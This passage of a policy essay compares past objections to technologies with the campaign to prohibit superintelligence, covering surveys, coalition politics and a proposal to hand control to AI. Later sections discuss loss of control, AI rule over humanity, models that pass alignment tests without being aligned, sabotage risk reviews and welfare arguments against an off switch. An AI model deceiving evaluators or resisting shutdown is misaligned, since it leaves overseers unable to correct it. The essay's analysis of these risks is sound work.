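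That pattern could simply mean that people condemn what they believe to be harmful. To test this, the researchers had people read one of two essays on the death penalty, one arguing that it was inherently moral and the other that it was inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other result. The essays changed readers' factual beliefs as well as their moral views. Readers who moved toward thinking executions were wrong became more likely to think that innocent people would be executed and less likely to think that executions prevented crime.

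A separate group of researchers found the same thing with estimates of physical danger. In the experiments behind *No Child Left Alone*, participants read about children whose parents had left them alone for a while and judged how much danger each child was in. They thought the child was in more danger when they disapproved of the parent's reason for leaving. WGBH's *why do we judge parents* (2016) quotes the researchers' summary that people think leaving children alone is "immoral and therefore dangerous".

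UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that people gave higher estimates of the danger to a child left alone when they could first say that the parent had done wrong. The researchers had expected lower estimates. If this carries over to technology, opponents who state their principle openly may keep making claims about safety, because saying that something is wrong may make it seem more dangerous.

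Moral coherence therefore predicts that when a reliability objection fails, people who also object on moral grounds will tend to adopt another. Suppose a man thinks it wrong to leave the dying with robots, and also believes that the robots drop people. A long trial persuades him that they don't. His moral judgment is unchanged, so he is again in the uncomfortable position of condemning something that seems harmless. He will readily notice a report that robots spread infection and be slow to question it. If somebody disproves that too, he will object that robots leave patients lonely or can be hacked. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call the general process factualization, in which people build factual-sounding justifications for their moral evaluations.

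Some past objections fit this pattern, including Meigs's belated point about pain and the forceps. Ramsey warned that IVF might lower children's IQ, so the procedure could still be considered dangerous however healthy the babies looked.

Moral coherence is easy to abuse, though, because a manufacturer can use it to dismiss any new safety claim as a rationalization. A claim can be true whatever the motive for investigating it. The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars was real, and federal investigators who had no moral objection to robotaxis thought it worth pursuing. Moral coherence also affects supporters, who will underrate the dangers of a technology they think is right. Perceived harm can shape moral judgments too. Gray and Schein hold that it usually comes first, and doctors such as Wiltbank did change their minds about chloroform when they saw it work. The death penalty essays show that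 moral views can change factual beliefs, but not how often they do.

One practical check is to ask opponents what evidence would satisfy them and write down the answer before the evidence arrives. Berg's group did this in 1974 and mostly kept to the answer.

### Remembered cases and imagined machines

The seven cases are a poor sample of the technologies people have feared. Writers return to anesthesia and IVF because those technologies succeeded, which makes the early opponents look foolish and the story worth telling. Leaded petrol seldom appears on such lists. Doctors correctly warned in the 1920s that it would poison the public, but companies sold it for decades anyway.

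This kind of selection can distort the record a good deal. Suppose 30 technologies raise fears of disaster, and 20 of them turn out to be safe. If historians write about 15 of the safe ones and 3 of the 10 dangerous ones, a reader will conclude that five in six fears were groundless, when the true figure was two in three.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because an objection that vanished completely leaves no campaigners to interview and no lawsuit to report. A study of surviving objections will therefore overstate how common they are. The size of either bias is unknown, because nobody has listed technologies at the time people first objected to them and followed every one to the end.

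Surveys avoid that problem, but their respondents imagine reliability rather than experience it. Friis and Riley's respondents had to accept the question's premise that the AI was better. Outside a survey, people have to be convinced, and the evidence comes from companies they may not trust. That would make the move from 30 to 58 percent too optimistic. But survey respondents also don't get to enjoy the benefits, so a survey that described a safe car in a sentence might have missed much of the change that living with robotaxis seems to have made in San Francisco.

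Answers about imagined machines also depend heavily on how the machines are described. In November 2022, 58 percent of Americans told the pollster YouGov that it would be morally unacceptable for a military robot to decide whether to kill someone. In the January 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Americans' average rating of a defense system that destroys enemy units on its own was at or above the midpoint of the scale. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but people also picture different things when they read "kill someone" and "destroy enemy units".

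### Meat that regulators had cleared

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in steel tanks. The US Food and Drug Administration said in November 2022 that it had no further questions about the safety of one company's chicken, and in June 2023 the Department of Agriculture allowed two companies to sell theirs. In May 2024 Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultivated meat. By the end of 2025 Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had banned it too, and Indiana and Texas had each imposed a two-year moratorium.

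States banned cultivated meat after the federal government had found it safe, contrary to the familiar account in which fear gives way to acceptance once safety is proven. Some state legislators never accepted that finding and said nobody knew the long-term effects, so strictly speaking the reliability objection was not solved. But Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promoted his state's ban mainly as a way to defend ranchers and resist a global elite that wanted to change what people eat, and a perfect safety record would not weaken either reason.

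Cultivated meat is also hard to explain with the theory about lost income. When Florida banned it, chicken was the only kind regulators had cleared, and only two restaurants in the country had served it. No cattle rancher had lost a sale to it. Some Nebraska ranchers opposed their state's ban and said they could compete without it. Any loss of income was still a prediction, and politicians were more eager to act on it than some of the ranchers were.

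The lack of visible beneficiaries explains more. Almost nobody had eaten cultivated meat, so legislators who voted to ban it were taking it away from almost no one. IVF already had patients, and robotaxis already had passengers, when politicians had to decide on them. If the lack of beneficiaries is the main reason the bans passed, cultivated meat might have fared better had supermarkets sold it before legislatures considered banning it. The moratoriums in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, and legislators who want to renew them will have to explain why more time is needed.

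## AI safety arguments and the coalition behind them

Opponents of superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) want a moratorium that lasts until the world has met two conditions, whereas the moratoriums on cultivated meat in Indiana and Texas end on a set date. Their main argument is that nobody knows how to control such a system. This is an objection about reliability, and alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, are trying to answer it.

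### A prohibition with two conditions

More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched on October 22, 2025. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

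Only the first condition, that scientists consider superintelligence safe, concerns reliability. Even if every scientist agreed that it was, superintelligence would stay illegal until the public wanted it. People who object on principle, or because they expect to lose out, can therefore sign without pretending that safety is their only worry. The institute's introduction to the statement lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity alongside extinction. By contrast, the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA from Berg's group dealt only with accidents.

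The second condition is vague, though, because the signatories don't specify how to measure public buy-in or who would decide whether it exists. The organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing similarly asked for broad societal consensus, and the National Academies settled for public input a little over a year later.

The signatories had different reasons for signing, some of which appear in the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A conditional opponent would describe it that way. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Better engineering would address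 only the first of his three complaints. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", which a perfectly controllable system could also do.

Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that humanity had a good chance of benefiting immensely if it solved both the control problem and the coordination problem. The control problem is how to make a superintelligence behave as its makers intend. The coordination problem is how to stop any person, company or government from abusing it, and how to stop anyone from building an uncontrolled one. He thought that perfect coordination would make control less urgent, because countries could agree not to run dangerous experiments, but that control without coordination would leave the world with no institutions to prevent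 abuse. According to Fortune (2026), in 2023 he had called the possible control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", behind the existential risks.

In his comment on the 2025 statement, Bengio still discussed how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", but he added that the public must have "a much stronger say". His opposition is conditional, and engineers can't meet his conditions on their own.

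### "Not yet" and "never" in the polls

Few pollsters have let people choose between "not until it is safe" and "never". One exception is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, including 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it. The survey also asked about expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the split for that question.

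Two other surveys each asked about only one of the two positions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should wait until they can demonstrate control. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults whether creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits.

| Survey | Kind of AI | Not until safe or controllable | Never, or wrong whatever the benefits |
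|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Matches skilled experts | 40% | 17% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Far exceeds the best humans | 34% | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Smarter than humans | 82% | Not asked |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Any AI | Not asked | 26.5% |

If everyone who said "not until it is safe" dropped their opposition once safety was convincingly proven, opposition to superhuman AI would fall from 64 percent to 30. The share saying "never" is also much higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. Respondents had read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations", so some of them may fear that it will work. But 30 percent probably overstates principled opposition, because in the experiments on genetically modified food, many people who seemed absolutely opposed had failed to imagine a safe version.

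The Future of Life Institute published the first survey to support its own campaign, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated the results. He said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5 percent who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, so it counts the roughly 11 percent who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

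The 82 percent in the AI Policy Institute poll agreed with a statement that didn't require them to choose between policies. When the pollsters made voters choose, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Many people who would vote for a ban would apparently accept something less strict. Similarly, support for a ban on local data centers fell from 57 percent to 38 once the alternative included safety rules and job protections.

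Eom and colleagues asked the question closest to a test of principle, and 49.5 percent of respondents disagreed that creating AI is wrong. But the description of AI they gave included apps that recommend films. Some people who accept those apps might still call superintelligence wrong, so the 26.5 percent figure may be too low as well as too high.

### Allies who disagree about everything else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want as many allies as possible. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, because opposing AI is a simpler message than opposing superintelligence. *Keep the Coalition Large* rejects that advice. A person who likes AI art or self-driving cars can still want to prevent human extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a coalition that required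 agreement on a long list of issues would not survive. They compare this kind of cooperation to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up during the Cold War to reduce the danger of nuclear war, even though each considered the other a terrible threat.

The coalition Yudkowsky and Soares want is narrower than the agreements Sunstein described. In his example, people could support a law protecting endangered species for different reasons, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to share one reason and set their others aside. That keeps the purpose clear while the danger lasts, but if the danger passed, the allies would no longer have a shared reason to work together.

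Others worry that allies may only appear to share a reason. The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for groups that unite behind a word while meaning different things by it. For example, people with different ideas of justice can all fight for "justice". *Conflationary Alliances* gives "safety" and "alignment" as possible examples. Trying to define the word precisely may break up the alliance.

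"Safety" and "alignment" can each refer to different goals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described AI leaders lobbying Washington over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it, which are nearly opposite policies. "Alignment" can mean that an AI does what its owner wants or that its own goals are good. A dictator's perfectly obedient AI is aligned only in the first sense.

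Critics of AI were already divided over the word "safety" in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but many researchers who study present harms such as discrimination objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argued that using "safety" only for preventing extinction implies that biased software is not a safety problem for the people it harms. The paper rejected the division into two camps as a caricature and held that the main real difference was over how likely AI is to escape human control. Because that is a question about reliability, evidence could bring the two sides closer.

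People concerned with present harms also complain that talk of extinction takes attention from their work. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) cites two early studies that suggest otherwise. In one, attention to AI ethics rose during 2023, after extinction became a major news story. In the other, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems. Häggström, a mathematician who sides mostly with the safety camp, considers neither study conclusive. The studies suggest the two groups can campaign at the same time without hurting each other, but don't show whether the groups would stay together after one got what it wanted.

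The value of a broad coalition also depends on what the coalition wants. Votes may be enough to pass a modest law, whatever the reasons behind them. An international halt to AI development would require governments to give up a great deal, and allies who joined over art or electricity bills might not support it for long.

### What would remain if alignment worked

If AI systems, however capable, reliably did what their developers intended, there would be no danger of them escaping control and killing people. The main argument for a prohibition would be gone, but five other arguments would remain.

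| Argument | Kind of objection | Effect of reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| A few people or companies gain too much power | Distributional | Makes it stronger |
| People gradually lose influence over their institutions | Distributional | Leaves most of it standing |
| AI takes jobs | Distributional | Makes it stronger |
| People should govern themselves | Principled | None |
| AI systems may have interests of their own | Principled | None, or makes it stronger |

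Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks who were willing to obey them. A government with obedient AI could do without most of these people. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 65 percent of adults called concentrated power a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said the same of human extinction. People rated each reason separately, so the survey doesn't show how many would oppose AI because of concentrated power alone. But if alignment removed the fear of extinction, campaigners would still have the argument about concentrated power, which is nearly as popular.

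*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes the second worry. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had reasons to treat ordinary people fairly well. As AI takes over more of this work, those reasons weaken. A company that replaces a manager with a better AI is acting sensibly, and so is the rival that copies it. After enough such decisions, people might have little influence left, even if no AI has malfunctioned or seized power.

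Countries that live on oil money instead of taxes give a rough idea of what could happen. Many are undemocratic, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, is a democracy. This suggests that people who still have power can protect it if they act early. Reliable AI might help by warning them about the problem, but it would not make them act, and any company that moved more slowly than its rivals would still be at a disadvantage.

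*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". An AI that explained itself honestly would help, if its explanations were simple enough for people to follow.

The leading AI companies disagree about how likely mass job losses are. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought mass job losses unlikely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). If Olah is right, making AI more reliable would speed up the losses, since employers hesitate to replace people with software that makes mistakes. People also complain that the burdens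 of data centers fall on nearby communities. Castro cites a survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their community and 77 percent worried about electricity prices.

The last argument in the table has the fewest defenders. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that some AI systems might soon matter morally in their own right. Nobody knows how to tell whether one does. If an AI can suffer, training it never to resist would leave it suffering without protest. People who take this possibility seriously are awkward allies for the rest of the coalition. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 86 percent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but someone who thought a system had an interest in staying on might have doubts about that.

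### An argument for handing over control

In November 2026, AI companies publicly argued over human self-government. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They compared this to driving, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

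People who object to AI rule only because AI would rule badly lose their objection once an AI governs better than people do. Fear of extinction can also make people more willing to accept AI rule. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI to end up ruling humanity. He didn't want this, but considered it "much better" than what he feared most, "that we might all die".

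Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of AI rule "the silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry don't necessarily think it is good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited Genesis, as some opponents of chloroform had. He said God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

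Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the day the Axios article came out. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, but Axios stood by its report. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He compared AI rule to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions faster. This objection was based on principle, whereas his case against autonomous weapons in February had rested mainly on reliability.

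Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more automation could save lives. The distinction is reasonable, but governing consists largely of tasks. If AI systems drafted the budget, assessed taxes and answered citizens' letters, elected politicians might still be in charge on paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of drift. A rule against AI government wouldn't specify at which task automation should stop.

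Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All of these companies have something to sell, and Anthropic had gone public the week before, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do. But the statements do show that the companies now expect the public to care about self-government as well as accidents.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they hoped other laboratories would agree to them. On its own, such a limit could restrict even a perfectly safe AI. But they called the limits "evolving", and their second principle would let developers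 pass each threshold once they had shown that the safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh, but the expert reports on gene editing also set conditions that companies then worked to meet.

### Five predictions

The earlier technologies suggest what might happen if scientists came to agree that very capable AI was safe. Later events could show any of these predictions to be wrong.

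1. **Researchers will leave the coalition first.** Berg and Watson did so in the dispute over recombinant DNA. The prediction fails if most AI researchers who signed the 2025 statement are still campaigning for a prohibition three years after they accept that superintelligence is controllable.
2. **Wide use will come before proof.** Patients chose chloroform while it was still killing people, and the Medical Research Council accepted IVF after two births. Once AI has patients or customers who depend on it, legislators will protect them, as Alabama's did with IVF. A legislature that knowingly cut off a popular AI treatment to preserve a general restriction would count against this.
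3. **The restrictions that last will be narrow.** They will cover uses that few people want for themselves, perhaps AI judges or AI command of nuclear weapons. If a general ban on superintelligence outlasted the fear of losing control while narrower bans disappeared, the prediction would be wrong.
4. **Workers' opposition will grow as AI improves, and they will continue to talk about safety.** The drivers' unions have done this with robotaxis. If unions dropped their demands for human staff because of a good safety record, with no protection for jobs in return, that would count against it.
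5. **Public consent will shrink to consultation.** As scientists get closer to agreement, official bodies will replace "strong public buy-in" with hearings and surveys, as they did with gene editing. A government that accepted the safety case but kept its ban because voters still wanted it would prove this wrong.

The second prediction has the most historical evidence. The first and fourth are each based mainly on evidence from one technology, and the fifth on evidence from expert committees that couldn't pass laws. Elected politicians might take public opposition more seriously.

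### Where the comparison fails

All five predictions about which objections will last assume that alignment succeeds and that people find out it has. They could not be tested if alignment failed badly enough to kill everyone.

Newspaper readers could see that Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was healthy. No single event could show that AI is safe in the same way, because success would mean that a catastrophe kept not happening. A long period without a disaster is also weaker evidence than people might expect. If companies released 20 powerful models and each carried a risk of about 14 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none caused a disaster. Twenty safe releases therefore couldn't rule out a risk that high under the usual statistical test.

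That calculation is generous because it assumes the models are alike. Waymo's cars do much the same job each year, so evidence about their safety accumulates. A new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own safety assessment.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, which becomes less reassuring as models improve. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment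 training, and they thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They relied on Anthropic's own report, so they could not check everything for themselves.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". These ratings are imprecise, but a change from "very low" to "low" is the opposite of what happened with robotaxis, where doubts shrank as the evidence grew.

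The measurements are also in doubt. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to pass the test without being aligned. John Snow could study fifty chloroform deaths and recommend a weaker vapor without worrying that chloroform acted differently under observation.

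The largest difference between AI and earlier technologies is that some AI failures could be permanent. When earlier technologies killed people, doctors, engineers and regulators learned from the deaths and improved the technology. If the first serious loss of control over a superintelligence were irreversible, there would be no chance to learn from it and try again. This possibility makes it more reasonable to demand proof of safety in advance than it was for chloroform or robotaxis.

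It also means the reliability objection may stay unanswered for a long time, so the coalition could last as long as the one against cloning. But cloning offered few people anything they wanted. Heritable gene editing is probably a better comparison, because it is also unsafe but has still attracted investors and a decade of expert reports on how to proceed. AI has far more customers than either. People may also trust much more powerful models because the ones they already have are useful.

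### Whether to state the principle now

People who would oppose superintelligence even if it were safe could say so now, while safety is still in dispute. An objection raised only after the danger has passed looks like an excuse, as Meigs's point about forceps did. Building an organisation around a principle also takes years. Asilomar shows the risk of leaving such questions for later. Critics who talk only about control may also inadvertently strengthen the case for a well-behaved AI government.

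One reply is that many of the critics mean what they say. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Christiano also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which counts against the cynical view that such warnings are a way to advertise powerful AI. It would be dishonest to tell people like him to campaign on human dignity if they are worried about losing control of AI.

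Another reply is that a wider case would split the coalition, as the dispute over embryos split the opponents of cloning in Congress. People who fear losing control of AI may want a few closely watched laboratories, while people who fear concentrated power may want many competing ones. Principled opposition is also less popular than opposition based on safety. In the polls, 82 percent would make companies wait until they can demonstrate control, but only about a quarter said creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits.

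Staying silent about their disagreement would not have saved the allies' cloning ban, however, because legislators eventually had to define what would be illegal. For a prohibition on superintelligence, the undiscussed question Stix and Maas warned about could be who may build it once scientists agree it is safe. The allies would have more time to look for a compromise if they argued about this before a bill was introduced.

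The two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage their allies to work on other issues, and object only to making agreement on those issues a condition of joining the campaign against superintelligence. An evangelical leader can sign the shared statement and publish a separate one explaining why even a safe superintelligence would be wrong, and Christiano doesn't need to do the same. People with principled or distributional objections probably lose more by waiting to raise them than the coalition would lose if they spoke up, since the introduction to the 2025 statement already mentions most of their concerns.

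They could also make the second condition harder to ignore by defining "strong public buy-in" before anyone claims to have it. A referendum would be enough, as would a vote in an elected legislature after scientists have reported that the technology is safe.
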